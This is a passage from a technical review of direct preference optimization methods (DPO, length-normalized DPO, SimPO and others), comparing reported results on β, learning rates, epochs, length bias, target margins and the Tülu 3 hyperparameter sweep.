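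The 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further than the larger ones at the same settings and began to over-optimize almost immediately. IPO declined least, with little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters, which fits its finite target for Δ. SLiC's loss has zero gradient on a pair once Δ reaches 1/β, yet SLiC declined much as DPO did. Unless few pairs reached that threshold, unbounded growth of individual margins cannot fully explain the decline.

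Two training statistics, the loss and the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly, were poor predictors of win rate within each model size. Mahadik and colleagues found the same with newer models. Picking the run with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on chat benchmarks, where 0 is the best configuration in the grid and 1 the worst. This is partly because β rescales the loss, but even among runs with the same β, the correlation between low loss and good overall scores ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes. Benchmark scores at intermediate checkpoints were more useful, and already helped to rank configurations after 20–30% of training.

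### Where the lost probability comes from

As the KL divergence grows, the chosen answers usually become less probable. Some of this likelihood displacement is almost unavoidable. If supervised fine-tuning has taught the reference policy to write answers like the chosen ones, the average log-ratio of the chosen answers is roughly the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the reference policy's own answers. That average equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero at the start and negative after any change to the policy. The argument is weaker for UltraFeedback, where other models wrote the answers.

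Rafailov and colleagues also plotted win rates against the fall in the chosen answers' probability. Win rates again rose at first and then declined as that probability fell. A fall is therefore not in itself a sign of failure, but a large one may be.

Much of the fall comes from a few tokens. Im and colleagues compared each token's log-probability before and after DPO, and counted drops of more than 2 nats as outliers. Their figures for two models are enough to calculate how much these tokens contribute.

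| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens examined | 58,655 | 55,261 |
| Outliers | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| Average change, all tokens | −0.30 nats | −0.16 nats |
| Average change, outliers | −4.1 nats | −5.9 nats |
| Outliers' share of the net fall | 68% | 68% |
| Average change, other tokens | −0.10 nats | −0.05 nats |

About two thirds of the net fall comes from outliers, which make up less than 5% of tokens. An average outlier in the Mistral model became about 60 times less probable, while the other tokens lost about 10% of their probability. The most common outliers are full stops, line breaks, and words such as "the" and "and", which look harmless. In OLMo, the outliers also include 37 end-of-answer markers. If the model becomes less likely to stop where the training answer stopped, its own answers may be longer.

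The gradient may explain why the damage is so uneven. When training changes a token's logit, the token's log-probability changes in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its probability. The log-probability barely changes when p = 0.99, but it changes almost as much as the logit when p = 0.01, and it has no lower bound. A drop from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the answer's log-probability by 4.6 nats but moves only about 1% of the probability at that position. This would explain how a model can write better answers while assigning much lower probability to the good ones it trained on.

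Meng and colleagues mention mathematics pairs in which changing one token turns a right answer into a wrong one, such as 2 + 2 = 4 into 2 + 2 = 5. If DPO only widens the gap between the likelihoods of the two answers, the correct token can become less likely along with the wrong one.

When training lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answer, the probability of other outputs rises. Rafailov and colleagues illustrated this with a small recurrent network with three possible actions at each step, which they fine-tuned on three sequences and then trained on a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences that were not in the data. In a language model, such sequences could be good answers or repetitive nonsense. General ability can decline well before the text becomes incoherent. In experiments by Im and colleagues,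 DPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 18.8% to 21.7% but lowered its average score on seven knowledge and reasoning tests by 3.3 points.

Their remedy, N-DPO, combines length-normalized DPO with a penalty on changes in the combined per-token probability of the two answers. On Llama, it kept the chosen answers close to their original likelihood. On Mistral and OLMo, the average log-probability per token of the chosen answers fell by 0.48 and 0.38 nats, further than under plain DPO, but both models' win rates were higher. The learning rate is a likely reason, since the best N-DPO runs used about three times DPO's rate on all three models. These results weaken the claim that N-DPO wins by reducing displacement. It may win partly because it tolerates larger steps.

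### One epoch or several

Zephyr is the best-known case for long training. After one epoch of DPO, it scored 7.00 on MT-Bench and won 86.1% of comparisons on the first version of AlpacaEval. The final model, trained for three epochs, reached 7.34 and 90.6% despite the apparent overfitting. The AlpacaEval gain is nearly three standard errors, so the choice of questions alone probably doesn't explain it. However, *PHOENIX* (2024), which applied the recipe to a German version of Mistral, called the MT-Bench gain from extra epochs marginal and trained for one.

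Meng and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion with the same base model and dataset. In preliminary runs, they tried one, two and three epochs with batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128. One epoch with a batch size of 128 was generally best for all the losses they compared, so they used those settings in the rest of their experiments. They give no scores for the preliminary runs.

The winning setting uses the fewest updates in the grid, while Zephyr's recipe uses the most. If the preliminary runs all used similar learning rates, those rates may simply have been too high for longer training. The result would then provide little evidence about three epochs at a third of the rate. The grid also included nothing shorter than one epoch, so the result doesn't show that one epoch is optimal.

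The two results conflict less than they seem to. The DPO model that Meng and colleagues trained from Mistral-Base scored 7.3 on MT-Bench with GPT-4 as judge, practically the same as Zephyr, with about a twelfth of the updates. Although they had also tuned β and the learning rate, and the supervised fine-tuning differed somewhat, a well-chosen short run seems to reach the score that took Zephyr three epochs. The tests also differ. Zephyr's evidence comes from MT-Bench and the first AlpacaEval, whereas Meng and colleagues relied mainly on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard and found that MT-Bench barely separated the methods.

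The effect of training beyond one epoch depends on the task. When Pan and colleagues doubled DPO from one epoch to two, the length-controlled win rate rose by half a point on a Base model and fell by 1.1 points on an Instruct model. The raw win rate stayed at 12.0% on the Base model and rose from 36.9% to 37.1% on the Instruct model. The legal model in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* did best with three epochs. Its accuracy after one epoch was 69.8%, at least 2 points lower than after three, and a fourth epoch lowered its validation result by half a point. That model learns to tell better answers from worse ones, and its test measures the same skill. A chat model has to write new answers, which the training pairs test only indirectly, so it is less surprising that its quality peaks early.

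Practitioners have not settled on one set of hyperparameters. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses two epochs with a batch size of 32, a learning rate of 5e-7 and β = 0.1. These settings are close to Zephyr's.

Results vary with the random seed, which determines such things as the order of the pairs, so small differences in these comparisons are hard to distinguish from noise. The legal sweep used a single seed. A later version of that model varied by 0.6 points (one standard deviation) over three seeds, more than the half-point loss from the fourth epoch. The gain from DPO can be much clearer. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trains models to describe their own internal activations in words. DPO improved its main score by 0.089 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.010, so one seed may be enough to show that DPO helped, but not that three epochs beat two.

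### Which learning rates won

Meng and colleagues found that the learning rate greatly affected the scores and that the best rate varied between losses, so they searched four rates for each loss. The table compares the rates they chose for SimPO with the best rates for plain DPO from two later searches. All of these runs lasted one epoch.

| Starting model | Loss | Best rate | Range searched |
|---|---|---|---|
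| Mistral-Base (7B) | SimPO | 3e-7 | 3e-7 to 1e-6 |
| Mistral-Instruct (7B) | SimPO | 5e-7 | 3e-7 to 1e-6 |
| Llama-3-Base (8B) | SimPO | 6e-7 | 3e-7 to 1e-6 |
| Llama-3-Instruct (8B) | SimPO | 1e-6 | 3e-7 to 1e-6 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Base | DPO | 1e-6 | 3e-7 to 1e-6 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | DPO | 6e-7 | 3e-7 to 1e-6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | DPO | 8e-7 | 3e-7 to 1e-6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DPO | 5e-7 | 3e-7 to 1e-6 |
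| Mistral-7B-Instruct | DPO | 1e-7 | 3e-8 to 3e-7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DPO | 3e-7 | 1e-7 to 1e-6 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | DPO | 3e-7 | 1e-7 to 1e-6 |

The Llama3.2 and Qwen2.5 rows come from Pan and colleagues, and the last three rows come from Im and colleagues. Three of the best values are at the edge of the range tested, so the true optimum may lie outside that range. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the best DPO learning rate is a third of the lowest rate that Meng and colleagues tried on any model.

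For SimPO, the Instruct models did best with higher learning rates than the Base models. In the DPO search by Pan and colleagues, the Base models did best with higher rates and also with a lower β. Both settings loosen the constraint on training, rather than one offsetting the other, which suggests that the Base models needed to change more during training.

Some tasks are less sensitive to the learning rate. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a small model to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases. With β fixed at 0.2, the learning rate made little difference, and the lowest value, 5e-6, worked slightly better than the rest. The model had already gone through nine epochs of supervised fine-tuning on that task, so DPO had little left to change.

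The best learning rate also depends on what the model is for. Mahadik and colleagues scored their 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on chat benchmarks and on fixed-answer tests. Both sets of scores were highest at β = 0.01, but chat quality peaked at a learning rate of 4e-7 and the fixed-answer average peaked at 2e-6, five times that rate.

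## Length normalization and the target margin

Standard DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens, so the same change per token shifts the total for a 500-token answer ten times as much as for a 50-token one. Length-normalized DPO and SimPO average over tokens instead, which weakens the influence of length on training. Averaging also changes the scale of β so much that a sensible value for one loss can ruin a training run with another.

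### Three losses side by side

Write |y| for the number of tokens in answer y. All three losses have the form −log σ(z), and they differ only in z.

DPO:

z = β · log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]

Length-normalized DPO:

z = (β/|y_w|) · log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − (β/|y_l|) · log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]

SimPO:

z = (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l|x) − γ

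The reference policy in plain DPO already partly corrects for length, because a long answer has a low log-probability under both the trained policy and the reference, and the two values largely cancel. But the log-ratio still varies more for long answers than for short ones. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason for also dividing by length.

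SimPO drops the reference policy. Meng and colleagues argue that a model generates answers using only its own probabilities, so training should compare those. DPO instead compares the ratios of those probabilities to the reference policy's. Among the training pairs that their DPO model ranked correctly by this measure, almost half had a chosen answer with a lower average log-probability than the rejected one.

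The two normalized losses are closer than they look. Splitting each log-ratio in length-normalized DPO into its two logarithms gives SimPO's formula with γ replaced by

γ_pair = β · [log π_ref(y_w|x)/|y_w| − log π_ref(y_l|x)/|y_l|]

Length-normalized DPO is therefore SimPO with a separate margin for each pair, set by the reference policy. Ahrabian and colleagues point this out, but they omit the necessary factor β from the margin. In the first worked example, the reference log-probabilities are −120 and −110. If both answers have 300 tokens, the averages are −0.400 and −0.367 nats per token, so with β = 2 the margin is −0.067. SimPO with β = 2 and γ = 1 has a margin of 1 for every pair.

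This changes which pairs get the most weight. Length-normalized DPO starts with z = 0 and a factor σ(−z) of 0.5 on every pair. In SimPO with β = 2 and γ = 1, the factor starts at 0.5 for a pair that the starting model already ranks correctly by 0.5 nats per token, and at 0.88 for a pair that it ranks wrongly by the same amount. Mislabelled pairs will often be of the second kind. For this reason, Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that length-normalized DPO may be less sensitive to wrong labels, though they did not test this with deliberately corrupted data.

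Conversely, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, describe SimPO as length-normalized DPO with an imaginary reference policy that ranks every pair correctly, always by the same amount per token. They blend the two margins as α · γ_pair + (1 − α) · γ, so that α = 0 gives SimPO and α = 1 gives length-normalized DPO. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an α between 0 and 1 worked better than either end.

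*AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead describes SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference policy, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. This is correct only when γ = 0. Under a uniform policy, all answers have the same average log-probability per token, so the reference terms cancel after length normalization and leave no margin. Without normalization, they leave a term that depends on the difference in length, about 10 nats per extra token for a vocabulary of 32,000. The paper's derivation gets a positive constant by assuming that chosen and rejected answers use separate parts of the vocabulary, which is not true of real answers.

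### Converting beta

If both answers have n tokens, z in length-normalized DPO is (β/n) · Δ, so the loss is exactly plain DPO with β/n in place of β. For two 300-token answers, β = 5 in the length-normalized loss is equivalent to β = 5/300, or about 0.017, in plain DPO, which is about a sixth of the usual 0.1.

Length-normalized DPO with β = 5 also needs a much larger margin before a pair fades than plain DPO with β = 0.1. In plain DPO, a pair's factor reaches 0.05 at 29 nats, or about 0.1 nats per token for 300-token answers. In length-normalized DPO, it reaches 0.05 at 0.59 nats per token, or 177 nats in total. If the change were spread evenly across the tokens of both answers, the model would have to multiply the probability of each chosen token by 1.34 and divide that of each rejected token by 1.34, compared with 1.05 for plain DPO.

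| β after normalization | Equivalent in plain DPO, 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | Factor reaches 0.05 at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00033 | 0.0001 | 29 nats per token |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.0067 | 0.002 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

For 300-token answers, plain DPO's common default β of 0.1 is equivalent to a normalized β of 30, which is higher than any value in the searches described here. Pan and colleagues' best values for plain DPO ranged from 0.005 to 0.05, equivalent to normalized values of 1.5 to 15.

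The usual search ranges for β in DPO and its length-normalized variants barely overlap once they are on the same scale, which matters when comparing the losses. Meng and colleagues searched 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for DPO and 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO. Dividing SimPO's values by UltraFeedback's average length of 305 tokens gives 0.0066 and 0.0082, both below the lowest value they tried for DPO. Ahrabian and colleagues searched five values from 0.01 to 0.5 for DPO and six from 1.0 to 3.5 for length-normalized DPO. If their training answers were about as long as the 120 tokens their best DPO model averaged, the second range converts to 0.008 to 0.029, which includes only the lowest DPO value. Their best length-normalized model wrote answers 16% shorter than the best DPO model's, with a 26% lower KL divergence and almost the same quality score. Some of that difference could be due to the lower effective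 β rather than length normalization.

Zhao and colleagues report that models trained with length-normalized DPO gave shorter answers than models trained with plain DPO at every β they tried. At least the difference in length, then, probably comes from the normalization.

### When the two answers differ in length

When the chosen and rejected answers differ in length, no single β in plain DPO matches a given β in length-normalized DPO. For example, with β = 5, 400 tokens in the chosen answer and 200 in the rejected one, length-normalized DPO multiplies the chosen answer's log-ratio by 5/400 = 0.0125 and the rejected answer's by 5/200 = 0.025, while plain DPO multiplies both by the same β.

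Suppose training shifts the log-probability of every token in an answer by 0.05 nats. The table covers two arrangements of the lengths. For each, it gives Δ, the sum that plain DPO uses, and the difference between the two average log-ratios, which is the same in both.

| Change per token | Δ, chosen 400 and rejected 200 | Δ, chosen 200 and rejected 400 | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
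| Chosen up, rejected down | +30 nats | +30 nats | +0.1 |
| Both up | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Both down | −10 | +10 | 0 |

The first row shows the change preference training is meant to produce, and length doesn't affect the sum there. The other two rows show changes unrelated to which answer is better, but plain DPO's loss still responds to them. If the chosen answer is longer, the loss falls when all text like these answers becomes more probable. If the rejected answer is longer, the loss falls when all such text becomes less probable. With β = 0.1, the factor on the pair goes from 0.5 to 0.27 when Δ reaches +10 and to 0.73 when it reaches −10. Neither change affects a normalized loss.

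An experiment in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) fits this account well. Lu, Li and colleagues used plain DPO to train the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 SFT model separately on two sets of 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs, one in which the chosen answer was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. The starting model averaged 49.7% on five fixed-answer tests. Training with longer chosen answers raised this to 51.0%, but training with shorter ones lowered it to 40.6%, and the IFEval score fell from 37.2% to 6.0%. The bottom row of the table suggests that this happened because the model can lower its loss on pairs with shorter chosen answers by making everything less probable.

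Their remedy, SamPO, keeps the sum but uses the same number of tokens from each answer. If the answers have 400 and 200 tokens, SamPO sums the log-ratios of 200 randomly drawn tokens from the longer answer and, separately, those of all 200 tokens from the shorter one. On the pairs with shorter chosen answers, SamPO averaged 49.7% and kept an IFEval score of 33.9%. Averaged over the random draws, SamPO's z is β times the shorter length times the difference of average log-ratios. SamPO therefore closely resembles length-normalized DPO, with a β of 0.1 · 200 = 20 for this pair, which is why it can use the same β as plain DPO.

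Lu and colleagues also tried a version of SamPO without sampling, which averages the log-ratios and multiplies the result by the mean length of the two answers. On the Tulu model it reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.5%, compared with 17.6% for SamPO and 15.0% for DPO. They attribute the gap to variation among tokens that averaging removes. But the two versions also differ in scale. For answers of 400 and 200 tokens, the averaged version multiplies by 300 and SamPO by 200, so the averaged version's effective β is 50% larger.

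A length penalty works in another way. R-DPO starts from the aim of maximizing the reward minus α for every token written. Solving for the reward as before then gives

z = βΔ + α · (|y_w| − |y_l|)

This method doesn't divide by length, although Lu and colleagues label it "Length-normed DPO" in their tables. When the chosen answer is longer, the added term makes z larger from the start, so the pair has less weight. The penalty can be very strong. With α = 0.05, the lowest value that Meng and colleagues searched, a difference of 100 tokens changes z by 5. A pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer starts with a weighting factor of 0.007, and one whose chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter starts at 0.993. With the 0.01 that Lu and colleagues used, the factors are 0.27 and 0.73. *AlphaDPO* prints the length term with a minus sign, which would favour longer answers.

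In Meng and colleagues' experiments, R-DPO's length-controlled win rate was 2.3 points higher than DPO's on Mistral-Base and within a point of DPO's in the other three settings.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduces LD-DPO, which reduces the weight of only the part of the longer answer that extends past the length of the shorter one. For answers of 200 and 400 tokens, it counts the first 200 tokens of both in full and multiplies the log-probabilities of the longer answer's last 200 tokens by a factor between 0 and 1. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a factor of 0.5 worked best, with a length-controlled win rate of 44.0%, against 40.2% for DPO, and answers that were 22% shorter. The comparison favours LD-DPO, because Liu and colleagues tried ten values of this factor and kept the settings of the other methods fixed. But a factor of 0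 did worse than 0.5, so the extra text in longer answers seems to carry some information about quality.

Their explanation of the length bias is less convincing than the result. They take the derivative of DPO's loss with respect to each answer's probability and find that it is inversely proportional to that probability. Since long answers are less probable, they conclude that DPO favours changing them. But an optimizer changes weights, which affect the loss through log-probabilities. The derivatives with respect to the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers are equal in size and opposite in sign. Long answers count for more because their log-probabilities are sums over more tokens, as Meng and colleagues say in their analysis of the gradient.

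In plain DPO, every token in a pair has the same weight in the gradient, so long answers dominate an update. Length normalization gives each answer the same total weight instead, so a token in a 50-token answer gets ten times as much weight as one in a 500-token answer. Adam cancels a factor that all gradients share, but it can't cancel this difference between long and short answers. Normalization also reduces the weight of a single decisive error in a long answer.

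On short dialogues, SimPO can make answers extremely short. Lu and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and the SimPO model's answers averaged 15 tokens, compared with 250 for DPO. Where the preferred answer in the dataset was "I'll give you the links", the SimPO model wrote "Sure!". GPT-4 still preferred the SimPO model's answers to those of the SFT model in 79% of comparisons. On summaries of Reddit posts, where omissions are easier to notice, the SimPO model won only 33% of comparisons.

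### The margin in nats per token

Taking β out of SimPO's z gives

z = β · [log π(y_w|x)/|y_w| − log π(y_l|x)/|y_l| − γ/β]

The ratio γ/β is therefore the target margin in nats per token, and γ alone is a poor measure of how demanding the target is. The table gives the ratio for the four settings that Meng and colleagues chose, and for a later run in which a stronger reward model ranked Llama-3-Instruct's answers. The fifth column expresses the ratio as how many times as probable the chosen answer's tokens must be as the rejected answer's, on geometric average, to meet the target. The last column gives the difference in average log-probability at which the factor σ(−z) falls to 0.05.

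| Setting | β | γ | γ/β (nats per token) | Probability ratio per token | Factor reaches 0.05 at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 2.3 nats per token |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, new ranking | 10 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

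The last row has by far the largest γ but only the second-smallest target, and its pairs fade earliest of the five runs.

The best settings for Mistral-Base and Mistral-Instruct lie at opposite corners of the search grid, with γ/β ratios of 0.8 and 0.12. These are the largest and smallest ratios possible with β at 2.0 or 2.5 and γ between 0.3 and 1.6, so a better ratio for either model may lie outside the grid. The best ratio also seems to depend on the model or its data, which makes fixed settings risky. Liu and colleagues used β = 2.0 and γ = 1.0, a ratio of 0.5, for all six of their models, and found that SimPO's length-controlled win rate was above DPO's on three and below it on the other three. They attribute this result to the missing reference policy, but an unsuitable margin would also explain it.

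SimPO's loss keeps falling after a pair reaches the target margin, whereas IPO has a target at which training stops. When the difference in average log-probability equals γ/β, z is 0 and the pair still has half of its maximum weight. A larger γ keeps pairs in training for longer, much as a smaller β does. It also restores weight to pairs that the starting model already ranks well. With β = 2, for example, a pair that the model ranks correctly by 1 nat per token begins at 12% of its maximum weight with no margin and at 40% with γ = 1.6.

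Meng and colleagues varied γ on Mistral-Base. As γ increased, the model correctly ranked a steadily larger share of unseen pairs, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. The average log-probability of the chosen answers also fell. This resembles the over-optimization that Rafailov and colleagues saw with a low β, and in both cases ranking accuracy did not reveal the problem.

The scale of β also explains why SimPO's performance collapsed when Lu and colleagues ran it with β = 0.1 for three epochs, the settings they used for most losses. They went back to β = 2.5 and one epoch for SimPO alone.

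For 300-token answers, β = 0.1 in SimPO corresponds to β = 0.00033 in a loss on summed log-probabilities. With γ = 1.4, the SimPO paper's value for Llama-3-8B, the target is 14 nats per token. An average log-probability cannot exceed zero, so the rejected answer's average would have to fall below −14. Choosing uniformly from Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens gives each token a log-probability of −11.8, so the model would have to rate the rejected answer as less likely than uniform random choice would make it. The factor σ(−z), which weights each pair, starts near 0.80 and is still 0.77 when the difference in averages reaches 2 nats per token; with β = 2.5 it would have dropped to 0.03. With Adam, a tiny β doesn't slow training, so the run comes close to one with an unweighted loss and no reference policy.

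Lu and colleagues changed β and the number of epochs together, so their results don't separate the two effects. Training for three epochs probably didn't cause the collapse by itself. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO for three epochs with tuned settings, and its length-controlled win rate was 48.4%, about the same as the 48.0% they got from one epoch.

SimPO can degrade a model even at a normal β. With β = 2.5 and one epoch, it lowered the Tulu model's length-controlled win rate from 10.0% to 7.8% and its GSM8K score from 40.6% to 29.6%. That run used a learning rate of 1e-6, the highest that Meng and colleagues searched, and a γ/β of 0.12.

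### Taking the parts away

Meng and colleagues removed the length normalization and the margin from SimPO one at a time, and later added each of them to DPO. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with standard errors of roughly 1 to 1.4 points.

| Loss | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without normalization | 11.9% | 19.1% |
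| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| DPO with a margin γ | 15.2% | 23.0% |
| Length-normalized DPO | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The margin raised SimPO's score by almost 5 points on Mistral-Base but only about 1 on Mistral-Instruct, which is unsurprising because the margin chosen for Mistral-Instruct was so small. Adding a constant margin to DPO helped neither model. Zhao and colleagues found the same on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where DPO's scores fell steadily as the margin γ increased. Both groups attribute this to the reference policy, which already gives each pair its own margin.

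Length normalization improved DPO on Mistral-Base enough to match SimPO, but made it worse on Mistral-Instruct. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. UltraFeedback's original pairs, which they used for Mistral-Base, have a strong length bias, while the pairs that Mistral-Instruct generated for itself have chosen and rejected answers of similar length. That explains why there was little to gain on Mistral-Instruct, but not why DPO lost 5 points there, which may have more to do with β.

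Without length normalization, SimPO produces a model whose probabilities have a clear length bias. On unseen answers from the Mistral-Base experiments, the rank correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 for this model, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard SimPO. The SFT model's correlation was close to standard SimPO's, so standard SimPO had added little length bias. These correlations don't measure how long the models' own answers are. On AlpacaEval 2, the standard SimPO model's answers were 26% longer than the DPO model's, despite its lower correlation.

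The drop from 21.5% to 11.9% is harder to interpret, because removing the division also changes the scale of β. If β stayed at 2.0, it acted on sums over hundreds of tokens, like a normalized β of 600 on 300-token answers. A pair would then lose almost all its weight once the chosen answer's total log-probability was 2.3 nats above the rejected one's. Differences between whole answers often run to tens of nats, so nearly every pair would have had either full weight or none, and those with none would mostly have had a shorter chosen answer. Consistent with this, Meng and colleagues found that the model learned poorly from pairs with a shorter chosen answer.

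Length bias seems to explain only part of the harm from removing normalization. Removing it lowered the score more on Mistral-Instruct (13.0 points) than on Mistral-Base (9.6), although the Mistral-Instruct preference pairs had hardly any length bias. On AlpacaEval 2, the Mistral-Instruct model trained without normalization also wrote answers 6% shorter than the full SimPO model's, so verbosity can't explain its lower score there.

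Some evidence for normalization doesn't depend on this question. CPO, another loss without a reference policy, uses summed log-probabilities and adds a term for imitating the chosen answer. Meng and colleagues searched β from 0.01 to 0.1 for it, a sensible range for sums. CPO still reached only 9.8% on Mistral-Base, and its answers were on average 50% longer than SimPO's.

Wu and colleagues got a very different result when they tested SimPO without length normalization. They compared it with DPO on three instruction-tuned models, using two sets of preference pairs for Llama-3.

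| Starting model | DPO | SimPO without normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct (8B) | 40.2% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3-Instruct (8B), second set of pairs | 51.1% | 49.2% |
| Mistral-Instruct (7B) | 20.3% | 30.5% |
| Gemma-2-Instruct (9B) | 70.2% | 71.2% |

SimPO without normalization had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO in three of the four cases. On Mistral-Instruct it reached 30.5%, whereas Meng and colleagues got 19.1% with nominally the same loss and model. A β suited to summed log-probabilities would explain such a gap, but Wu and colleagues don't give the β for these runs. Their setup must also differ in other ways, since their DPO model scored 6.5 points lower than the one Meng and colleagues trained. Normalization could still be useful, because the comparison doesn't include normalized SimPO or any base model trained on UltraFeedback's original pairs, where length bias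 is strongest. On Mistral-Instruct the raw win rate was 38.2%, nearly 8 points above the length-controlled one, which suggests that long answers won some of those comparisons.

RainbowPO gives a cleaner test of normalization because, when adding it, Zhao and colleagues retuned β but kept the learning rate and other training settings fixed. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three epochs on pairs of its own answers and added one component at a time.

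| Loss | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.9% | 42.3% |
| + length normalization | 44.3% | 42.4% |
| + blended reference policy | 47.5% | 45.9% |
| + adjusted warmup | 48.5% | 45.9% |
| + scaling by the uncertainty of each prompt | 51.7% | 47.9% |

With β retuned, normalization raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.4 points and barely raised the raw one, while making answers 10% shorter. With Llama-3-70B as judge, the length-controlled rate rose by 3.6 points and the raw rate by 1 point. These gains are modest compared with what tuning alone can achieve. When Zhao and colleagues tuned plain DPO's hyperparameters further, plain DPO reached 43.7%, within a point of the normalized version.

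Length normalization had a larger effect when combined with the other changes. Removing it from the full method lowered the length-controlled win rate by 6.0 points, about twice as much as removing the scaling by uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues also found that blending the reference policy with a constant margin raised the win rate by 3.2 points when added after normalization, but lowered it by 1.7 points when added to plain DPO.

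## The Tülu 3 sweep and the recipes that followed it

Several later open models took their DPO settings from a sweep of just eleven runs. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) turned Meta's Llama 3.1 models into chat models. The team released the data, code and settings. To choose a method for the preference stage, they trained an early SFT model on UltraFeedback with each of length-normalized DPO, plain DPO, SimPO and PPO.

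| Method | β | Learning rate | Epochs | Batch size | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | | | | | 55.7 | |
| Length-normalized DPO | 2 | 5e-7 | 3 | 32 | 46.8 | −8.9 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 5e-7 | 3 | 32 | 53.4 | −2.3 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 10 | 5e-7 | 3 | 32 | 55.2 | −0.5 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 15 | 5e-7 | 3 | 32 | 55.7 | 0.0 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 1e-7 | 3 | 32 | 56.1 | +0.4 |
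| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 5e-7 | 1 | 32 | 57.3 | +1.6 |
| Plain DPO | 0.1 | 5e-7 | 3 | 32 | 55.2 | −0.5 |
| SimPO, γ/β = 0.5 | 2 | 5e-7 | 1 | 128 | 51.8 | −3.9 |
| SimPO, γ/β = 0.3 | 10 | 5e-7 | 1 | 128 | 52.9 | −2.8 |
| PPO | 0.0325 | 1e-6 | 1 | 64 | 54.5 | −1.2 |
| PPO | 0.05 | 1e-6 | 1 | 64 | 55.5 | −0.2 |

The score is an average over Ai2's test suite, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction following and safety. AlpacaEval 2 is one of about a dozen tests, so these scores depend much less on chat win rates than the results of Meng and colleagues do. Only two of the eleven runs beat the starting model.

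### What each comparison isolates

The first four runs differ only in β, and the score rises by 8.9 points from β = 2 to β = 15, but the best run only matches the SFT model. Three epochs at a batch size of 32 take about 6,000 steps, as in the Zephyr recipe, and with a low β the training pairs keep changing the model for most of that time. These runs therefore mainly measure how well β limits the damage from too much training, and are poor evidence about which β is best in a run of the right length.

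With β = 5 and a learning rate of 5e-7, training for one epoch instead of three raises the score by 3.9 points. Keeping three epochs and cutting the rate to 1e-7 raises it by 2.7. Both changes reduce the learning rate summed over all training steps, the first to a third and the second to a fifth. The cause of the 1.2-point difference between the two runs is unclear, because the 1e-7 run both repeated every pair and had a smaller sum. Three epochs at about 1.7e-7 would have matched the sum of the one-epoch run and shown whether repeating the pairs lowers the score.

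Lambert and colleagues report one score per setting and no spread between random seeds. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes a later Ai2 model, reports three supervised fine-tuning runs with the same listed settings, which scored 49.59, 49.74 and 49.97 on a similar set of tests. This is only a rough guide, since DPO runs may vary more, but the 3.9-point gain from fewer epochs is almost certainly real. The half-point difference between β = 10 and β = 15 may be noise.

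The published sweep includes only one length-normalized run of a single epoch, the training length that Lambert and colleagues adopted. The sweep therefore doesn't compare β = 5, which many others have since copied, with any other β at that length. At three epochs, β = 5 was the second worst of four values. Lambert and colleagues say they tuned the method further after the sweep, so they may have tried other values without reporting them.

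### Is length-normalized DPO the best method?

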